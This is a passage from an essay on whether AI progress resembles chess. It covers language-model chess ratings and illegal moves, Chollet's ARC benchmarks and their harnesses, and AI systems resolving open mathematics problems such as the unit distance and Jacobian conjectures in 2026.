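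AlphaProof is a narrower system with a perfect checker. After its main training, it solved about 30% of past olympiad problems (excluding geometry) with only 300 passes of its search. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions of the same network could not reach that level even with vastly more search. More search helped the finished system, but slowly. Increasing computation 360-fold, from two minutes to twelve hours on one chip, raised its score from 33.2% to 43.7%. Further reinforcement learning on variants of each problem raised it to 58.3%, but took 500 chip-days a problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that AlphaProof sometimes finds proofs unlike the known human ones, so it was not just getting better at imitating mathlib.

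The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one is also blurry for long arguments, where success depends largely on reliability. In a proof of 1,000 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Training that made this difference would only improve the model's reliability on steps it could already do, but it would put within reach a proof that no feasible amount of computing power could have produced before.

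The results on open problems in 2026 make it harder to maintain the simplest sceptical reading, that models only retrieve solutions they have read. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. It was a question about colouring the links of a network with many colours while avoiding triangles of a single colour. No training text contained the proof. But the result doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. To find out, someone would have to give the model from before reinforcement learning thousands of attempts at the same problem and use a checker to look through them.

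## How well language models play chess

Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, language models can write software, translate and explain the rules of chess, but for years they played the game badly and often made illegal moves. In the summer of 2025, the engineer Robert Caruso had ChatGPT and then Microsoft's Copilot play Video Chess, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 console, and both lost.

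The contrast suggests that a system can have either chess skill or broad ability without the other. Anyone who thinks Deep Blue's victory was no evidence of general intelligence can't treat poor chess alone as proof that a system lacks it. But besides choosing poor moves, as weak human players do, the models chose illegal ones, such as moving one piece through another, which people who have learned the rules rarely do. AGI is measured against what people can do, so an inability to follow the rules of chess is a small but real shortfall.

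### Ratings from 2025 to autumn 2026

Under Elo, the standard chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Websites such as Lichess and Chess.com have their own scales, so ratings from different sources are only roughly comparable.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could get through a whole game. On each turn, a model could ask for the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The 29 models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average, and 72% of their games ended because the model kept giving invalid answers or never made a move. The 15 reasoning models won 45%. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won every game. Against a chess engine,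 o3 at low effort earned a rating of about 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a network trained to play like a human amateur.

Models have improved a lot since then. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has them play each other and engines with known Lichess ratings. A model receives the position and the moves so far. If it gives an illegal move, it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

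| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (no reasoning) | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 | 100% |
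| GPT-5 (minimal) | 201 | 112–289 | 214 | 91.9% |

The first three came out in autumn 2026. The leaderboard's rough conversion to international ratings puts them at about 2130, 1760 and 1650, in the range of good club players and well below a grandmaster's 2500. The intervals are wide because there are few games, but language models can now play chess.

A model's chess rating is a poor guide to its general ability. The outlier is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023. It does not reason at length before answering, yet it ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model that is far more capable at almost everything else. Perhaps GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's training included more or better records of chess games.

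The ratings also depend heavily on the test. *ChessBench* (2026) rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 in July, the highest of any model it covered. The Lichess leaderboard rates the same model at 2178, and *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates it at 2201. On a single scale, a player rated 2178 would be expected to score 99.7% against one rated 1149. Different scales probably explain some of the gap, and differences in what the model is shown and how illegal moves are penalised may explain much of the rest.

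### Illegal moves

The fullest argument that language models struggle to make legal moves is in a summary of the *ChessBench* results written by Claude. *ChessBench* multiplies the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%. Claude concludes in the summary that language models lose track of the board because of their architecture.

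The experiment with the list suggests that working out which moves are legal is a large part of the difficulty. But Opus still failed 27% of the time, even though picking a move from a list takes no knowledge of chess, so some failures must have another cause, such as the format of the answer.

Kolasani and colleagues found something similar when they varied their set-up. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73% against the random player in the standard version and 97% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose one. *A Harness for LLM Chess* argues that models are terrible at chess "mostly because we're prompting them badly", and describes a system that gives them memory and enforces legal moves. That is a reasonable way to get better games, but it can't show whether the model would have followed the rules on its own.

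Illegal moves are now rare but still occur. If errors are independent, GPT-6 Astra's legal-move rate of 99.5% means that about 18% of 40-move games would include at least one attempted illegal move. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 98.2%, slightly more than half would.

### Recall or reasoning

Critics think that the models' chess is mostly recall. A chess column in The Spectator observed that millions of games are available online and that models have presumably absorbed many of them. Almost all the games it described began with the Sicilian defence, and the opening often made sense, but the play remained "woeful". On this view, a system that could reason from the rules should play much better with so many games to learn from.

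Defenders reply that most intelligent people also play poorly, that developers did not train these models for chess, and that targeted training would fix the problem.

The two readings predict different results in positions unlike any in the training text. If models mainly recall, they should choose weaker moves there and also break the rules more often, even though the rules don't change. If they can reason but lack practice, they should still choose weaker moves, as people probably would, but the moves should stay legal, and more time to think should help.

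Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Known openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Positions reached by ten random moves from each side, none of them in the database. They still look something like the early part of a game.
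- Boards with the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares, which would hardly ever arise in play.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move without using tools. The researchers compared the move with Stockfish's evaluation and measured the loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves.

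| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

(The GPT figures come from a second notation in which the models also gave their moves. Claude's last figure includes 200 answers that hit a length limit. Without those it is 54.3%.)

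When used with little or no reasoning, the models played worse in less familiar positions, as the critics would predict. Gemini lost an average of 14 centipawns a move in known openings, 207 after random moves and 729 with randomly placed pieces. In those last positions, even the GPT models' legal moves were no better than legal moves picked at random.

The results for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning fit the defenders' prediction better. It made no illegal moves in the first two categories, and on the random boards reasoning cut the share of illegal moves from 65% to 12.4%. Its average loss there fell from 838 centipawns to 287, which is still about the value of a bishop on every move. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has memorised, because the percentage improvement per token was smallest on the random boards. That reading seems strained, because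 the positions after random moves were not in the database either, and reasoning cut illegal moves there from 21% to none.

The random boards are also harder for reasons that have little to do with novelty. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the known openings, and a player in check must make a move that ends it. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards with a check and 0.9% of those without, so almost all of its remaining illegal moves there came in positions with a check. For the other models, check explains only part of the increase. Without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves was still 19 percentage points higher on the random boards than after random moves.

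Move quality is harder to interpret. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 25 times as high on random boards as in known openings. Some of that decline reflects harder positions, because loss also varied widely for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela never moved illegally, but its average loss was nearly 14 times as high in its worst category as in its best.

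Nobody tested people on the same positions, but Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which human players who had to spot checks made mistakes less than 1% of the time, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. This supports their view that people stay within the rules in unfamiliar settings, though reading new symbols differs from facing a random board.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 positions that Epoch generated and that appear in no other source, each with a single best move. Five people, most of them experienced tournament players, tried about 20 puzzles each and solved between 40% and 75%. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. It scored only a little below the weakest of the five, so its performance did not collapse on new positions.

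The ratings of autumn 2026 also rule out the simplest version of the critics' view, that models only repeat moves from positions they have seen. When Pleiss and colleagues simulated games between strong engines, they found positions missing from the database after about nine moves. A model rated around 2000 must therefore play most of a game from positions it has probably never seen. It could still be combining familiar patterns, and testing it on random boards would help show how much its play depends on them. The newest model in the study dates from February 2026.

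### Whether training for chess fixes the problem

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network that language models use, trained on chess alone. It learned to predict the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish in more than 500 million positions. The training data excluded every position that could arise only after a pawn had been promoted, such as one with three white queens.

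The network always moved legally on ordinary positions, about 97% of the time on the kinds of position removed from its training data, and 90% of the time on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Strategy carried over less well. The network matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary positions, about 30% of the removed kinds and 2% of the boards full of knights. The legal-move results are evidence against the claim that the architecture prevents a model from learning the rules. The boards full of knights were an easier test than the random boards in one respect, because Black had only a king and so White was never in check.

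Teaching chess to a general language model has been harder. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train existing models on chess produced only modest strength. They instead connected a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero and trained the model to read the network's internal representation of the board. The combined system then analysed the positions after its most promising moves, merged the analyses into a single explanation, and trained on the result. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess.

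Most of that strength seems to come from the engine's network. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), the network is rated 2987 on its own, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The defenders are therefore right that a transformer can learn chess when trained for it, but this system doesn't show that training alone can bring a general language model to the same level.

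### Writing a chess program instead

A model that could run code could write a program that uses alpha-beta search, or download Stockfish, instead of choosing moves itself. The tests mostly prevent this. Kolasani and colleagues offered models only their three actions, Epoch AI gives models a single tool for submitting an answer, and Pleiss and colleagues used the prompt to forbid tools.

Barring language models from writing a chess engine makes sense for studying recall and reasoning, since writing one is a programming problem. But it makes the results less relevant to AGI, which is about what work a system can get done. Deep Blue's designers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and nobody considers them less intelligent for needing a machine to do it. A language model that wrote a strong chess program would have done something Deep Blue could not, even if the model played badly without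 the program.

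## Abstraction puzzles, a test designed to avoid the chess problem

A language model's chess rating is weak evidence of what else it can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought the same of skill at any task developers know about in advance. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure more general ability. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, has since issued two new versions. By November 2026, AI systems had nearly perfect scores on all three.

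### What Chollet took from chess

In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need them too. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet agreed that people use these abilities to learn chess and much else, but argued that engineers can build a chess program through shortcuts that use none of them. After Deep Blue, he wrote, researchers knew how to build a chess machine, but neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

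In Chollet's view, developers can "buy" skill either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and look up the one most like the current situation. With enough entries it would play very well, but it would fail at a different game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were not much better than such a program. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found strategies that beat it reliably.

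This gives him an answer to people who complain about the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a program may play well because its engineers used their own general ability to build it. On this account, someone can consistently admire a grandmaster's intelligence and deny that Deep Blue was intelligent, even though Deep Blue played better.

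### A definition based on learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is how well the system ends up doing it.
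- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contained before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it received during training, on the same scale.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if you have both the original system and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

He measures these shares by the length of computer programs. If the shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long and 400 of those bits are still missing, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4.

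Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and each received 0.3 of experience. The first began with priors of 0.1, so its result is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second began with priors of 0.5, so its result is 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. By this measure, the second system is half as intelligent, although it performs just as well. If engineers had built in the whole solution, as Deep Blue's roughly did, the system would have nothing left to work out, so the difficulty and the result would both be zero.

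Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula also leaves out computing power. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions, but his own definition concerns only information, so a system that thinks for a year about three examples is not penalized for the time.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet's definition written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether such a broad concept can be reduced to it. Chollet himself wanted a definition that researchers could use, and did not claim that his was the only correct one.

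### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a miniature puzzle in the same style, with 0 for black, 2 for red and 5 for grey:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 2 0     0 0 0      2 0 2     ? ? ?
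0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 2 0      0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 5     2 0 5      0 5 0     0 5 0      5 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Red squares fall until they land on a grey square or reach the bottom. The answer, from the top row down, is 0 0 0, then 2 0 0, then 5 0 2. The first example also fits a simpler rule, that red squares go to the bottom row, but the second example rules that out. Neither example has two red squares, so the solver must also infer that each one falls separately.

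Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30, with 3.3 examples on average. In the original version, the solver had three attempts to produce the whole output grid, including its size, with every square correct. Chollet wrote most of the puzzles by hand so that nobody could solve them all by working out how one program had generated them. The puzzles require only what he took to be innate human knowledge: that objects persist and can block each other, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. He released 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept another 200 private. Three people with high IQs solved every puzzle between them.

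### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. Systems built for the puzzles did better. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the test's three versions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of hidden puzzles with a computing bill under $10,000, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. The first setting cost about $20 a puzzle by the estimate published at the time, and at the same rate the second would cost roughly $3,400. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. It later raised its cost estimates for o3 about tenfold.

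Chollet wrote in the announcement that o3 could adapt to new tasks, which no earlier GPT model could do, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he said that even passing the test would not amount to AGI. He predicted that the next version of the test might bring o3's score below 30% even with heavy computation, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

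### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but changed the puzzles. In 2020, teams using brute-force search through combinations of simple operations had collectively solved 49% of the first version's hidden puzzles, so ARC Prize removed the kinds that such a search could solve. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. For each puzzle, at least two people found the solution within two attempts, though the average participant solved about 60% of those they tried.

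Language models without long reasoning scored about zero, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released publicly scored about 3%. In early December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the winners of the 2025 competition had reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. At that time, the best commercial model had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that repeatedly improved answers from Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle.

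Scores in 2026 were much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The competition has its own hidden puzzles, and its winning programs must run offline. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, with Yi-Chia Chen scoring highest at 91.25%.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the paired grids with small games in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and the possible actions, but isn't told the rules, the goal or what anything on the screen is. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test models, and 55 private ones for the competition, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed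 every level without having seen the game before.

ARC Prize scores an AI on each level by dividing the number of actions a roughly median human player took by the number the AI took, then squaring the result, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level. Levels the AI doesn't complete count as zero.

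Squaring makes low scores easy to misread, because an AI that finished every level of every game with ten times as many actions as the human would score only 1%. The models of spring 2026 scored low because they failed most levels outright. The best score at launch was 0.51%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both still below 1% in May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July.

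OpenAI was puzzled by that result, since the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the result to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness discarded the model's reasoning between moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and let the model compress old material, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

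ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
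| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also gives its costs. Across the 55 games, the costs average about $475 a game with the standard harness and $342 with the adapter. More reasoning often made a run cheaper because the model finished in fewer moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

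The adapter figures seem fairer to compare with people's scores, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. The adapter also contains nothing about these particular games, so it doesn't reveal the answers. But the gap means that a score measures a model and its software together.

### Whether the winners bought their skill

Chollet designed the puzzles so that a system couldn't score highly just by drawing on extensive built-in knowledge or training data. The successful systems used three methods, often in combination, and not all of them are the kind he meant to rule out.

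Training on similar puzzles comes closest to the chess problem. Chollet wanted tasks that would be hard to generate new data for, but developers found ways to do it. Rotating and reflecting a grid gives eight versions of a puzzle, and swapping the colours gives many thousands more. Competitors often train a network on such variants of the puzzle it is about to answer. The 2025 winners also used a large collection of artificial puzzles. That year, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model used the benchmark's usual colour names for the digits in a grid without being told them, which suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training.

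Chollet allowed entrants to use the public training set, so o3 followed the rules in using it. Training on thousands of extra manufactured puzzles is different, because they are the kind of experience his formula divides by. Vakde used much less data in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the benchmark's own puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version. Setting aside language models and systems that use many synthetic puzzles, Vakde considers ARC unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

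Other systems write programs to solve the puzzles. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1 by having a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, according to a copy of ARC Prize's community leaderboard, *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. The example pairs can be used to reject programs that get them wrong, but this check is imperfect because a wrong rule can fit every example.

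Chollet recommended this method, so it is hard to call it cheating. His 2019 paper sketches a solver that generates candidate programs, keeps those that fit the examples and submits the best three. But a program search can also be a lot like Deep Blue. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver that has no neural network and combines an evolutionary search with hand-written pattern detectors. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Search and built-in knowledge can evidently still solve some puzzles in the second version, but far too few to explain scores above 90%.

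Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, applied the idea to games. Their harness has a language model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, correct it, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score on the semi-private ones was below 8%. They used a second model to rerun any game that scored under 80 and kept the better result. People supplied the method of investigation, which Chollet might reasonably count as a prior. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being given such a procedure. ARC Prize observed it describing each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for planning moves.

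The last method is long reasoning, which uses more computing power to improve performance. Chollet's formula doesn't penalize this, and neither does the ARC-AGI-3 score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can do unlimited internal computation without losing credit, but loses three-quarters of the credit if it takes twice as many actions as a human. ARC Prize evidently thinks that computation should matter, because its leaderboard plots scores against cost. That seems right for judging whether a system is practical. Computation matters less for the comparison with chess, because longer reasoning adds no information to a puzzle's three examples, and the system still has to find a rule that nobody gave it.

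ARC-AGI-3 therefore provides the best evidence that the skill did not come simply from extensive training on similar tasks. The games were hidden, and Astra learned their rules in about as few moves as people did. But the score counts only what happens during a game. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of other invented games beforehand, and hiding the test games does not prevent that. Most human players have a similar advantage, since they have played video games before. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match people's efficiency without forming the same abstractions.

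### Whether new versions move the standard

AI systems needed about five years to pass 85% on the first version, less than fifteen months on the second, and a little over five months on the third. Each time, ARC Prize has moved on to a harder version. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

To a critic, this repeats what happened with chess. People pick a task because machines are bad at it, machines master it, and the same people announce that it wasn't the real test. While the scores were low, people also used them to point out the models' limits. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted the model's "scandalous" 7.8% with its triumphs in mathematics. Less than two months later, another OpenAI model scored 99.9%. Anyone who treated the first figure as evidence that language models lack general intelligence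 ought to treat the second as evidence in their favour, even if it isn't proof.

ARC Prize defends the new versions by saying that the aim has stayed the same and each version fixed a known weakness. ARC-AGI-2 removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles that come with examples with tasks in which the player has to decide what to try. Chollet had announced much of this in advance. In 2019 he listed the weaknesses of his own test, including possible shortcuts and a format that was too closed. He planned competitions to expose the shortcuts, said he would keep adding puzzles, and suggested an interactive version that would measure how much feedback a solver needs. Announcing changes in advance is much better than explaining away a result afterwards, and nobody did as much for chess.

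The defence works less well for Chollet's expectations of what a solution would mean. In 2019 he conjectured that a program with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, and that its scope would be close to that of human thought. He called these claims highly speculative and compared them with Newell's hopes for chess. By December 2024 he no longer thought a pass would mean so much, because o3 had come close to one and still failed easy puzzles. ARC-AGI-1, like chess, had turned out to require less than its advocate had hoped.

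*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that tests of this sort may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. New versions of the tests can't answer this objection. Researchers would need to check whether systems that do well on the puzzles also do well at unrelated work, as psychologists do with IQ tests. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had done this for ARC, and he proposed doing it once AI systems could solve the puzzles, which many now can.

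### What Chollet said would count as AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single set of puzzles could show that a system has this ability. In the o3 announcement, Chollet offered a more practical criterion: we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

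By this criterion, replacing one version with another is part of the test. ARC-AGI-3 showed in March 2026 that such tasks still existed, because people could complete the games and the best model scored 0.51%. If ARC Prize tries hard to build a fourth version and can't find anything that stumps the current models, Chollet will have to take that as a sign of AGI. He committed to this two years ago, so nobody needs to guess what he would have accepted.

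ARC-AGI-4 may not fit the criterion, however. Ordinary people can easily work out that red squares fall, but many would struggle to produce an original idea on demand. If most people also find the new tasks hard, a low score for AI would no longer show the kind of gap that Chollet described, and the charge of moving the standard would be much stronger. ARC Prize can avoid this by testing the tasks on members of the public first, as it did for the last two versions.

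The criterion is also stricter than most definitions of AGI in one way, because a system that could do almost every job better than people would still fail if it couldn't solve one kind of simple puzzle. It is looser in another way, because the tasks have to be short enough to test on volunteers, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to run a project for six months.

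## From olympiad problems to open problems in mathematics

AI models won olympiad gold medals in July 2025, and over the next sixteen months AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Even OpenAI's team had thought research breakthroughs were a long way off. Deep Blue's skill at chess never carried over to anything else. If olympiad mathematics were like chess in this way, the models that won the medals should have made little progress on research.

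### The gap as people saw it in 2025

Contestants can infer a lot about a problem from the fact that it was set in a contest. The organisers already have a solution, and it is short enough for a school student to find in about an hour and a half. A contestant whose argument has run to ten pages can guess that it is on the wrong track. Mathematicians working on an open problem have no such hints. The proof may need hundreds of pages or a method nobody has invented, and the statement may be false. Experts have usually tried the obvious approaches already.

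In a Sequoia Capital interview with OpenAI's olympiad team shortly after the contest, its leader, Alexander Wei, compared how long problems take someone good at mathematics. He estimated a few seconds for a primary-school problem and about 1.5 hours for an olympiad problem, but about 1,500 hours for a real research breakthrough. Wei called this a "very intimidating gap". Asked whether models might solve Millennium Prize problems within a year, he said those were "still very far away". He also thought the models were better at problems with many small steps than at hard combinatorics, which often takes a leap of insight.

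His colleague Noam Brown said that a sceptical Stanford mathematician had been sending OpenAI the same research problem with each new reasoning model. The olympiad model could not solve it either, but it now recognised that it had failed. Other mathematicians were still unimpressed at the end of the year. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI in a December 2025 interview as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

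### May 2026: the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen carefully. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance exactly 1, because you can move a whole unit along either axis, or 3/5 along one and 4/5 along the other. Finer grids allow more such moves, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε above zero, a large enough set of points would have fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs.

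An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians explained and simplified its argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of a grid, written as complex numbers, belong to one of the simplest number fields, which are systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The model used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated fields. At stage f, the construction gives at most Aᶠ points and at least about Bᶠ pairs of points at distance 1, where B is slightly larger than A. If A were 100 and B were 110, n points would form at least about n^1.02 such pairs, more than the conjecture allows.

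The model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the exposition. The model's reason for trying number fields, according to its working, was that the best arrangements might require enormously complex algebraic numbers, which could be "a source of possible counterexamples". Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. Mathematicians had already used similar sequences of fields to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but applying them to points in a plane was the kind of leap that Wei had said the models were bad at.

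People soon improved on the result. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that a single prime number could replace the several that the model had used. The simplified argument gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which narrowly beats the conjecture. Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Senger had been stuck on a related question since 2021 and published his unfinished work because of the new interest.

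*Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes an AI system for translating research papers into Lean, reports a 14,831-line version of the unit distance disproof. This version assumes two older theorems, whose statements the researchers checked by hand. The same system translated the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in only 5,713 lines. That conjecture is that if a network can't be disconnected by removing a single link, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In July, someone submitted a 1.2-million-line version of the unit distance disproof, made with human help, according to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

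### July and August: the Jacobian conjecture and others

In July, Anthropic's commercial model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn n numbers into n other numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, you can reverse the map near any given point. The conjecture was that some polynomial formula would then reverse it everywhere. Fable's example shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open, and Yang-Hui He writes that every mathematician he knows is now fixated on it.

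You can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without Lean, by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it, although trial and error might explain it more easily than the year's other famous results because it is so easy to check.

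In August an internal OpenAI model found the first group that is not sofic, meaning roughly that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it well. An internal Claude model settled a question about 80 years old by showing that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a system of complex-number coordinates that fit together over the whole sphere. The paper is about 120 pages long, and Claude then translated the entire proof into Lean. By early September, Claude had also finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 14 million lines long, in eleven days. Experts had expected this to take them much of a decade.

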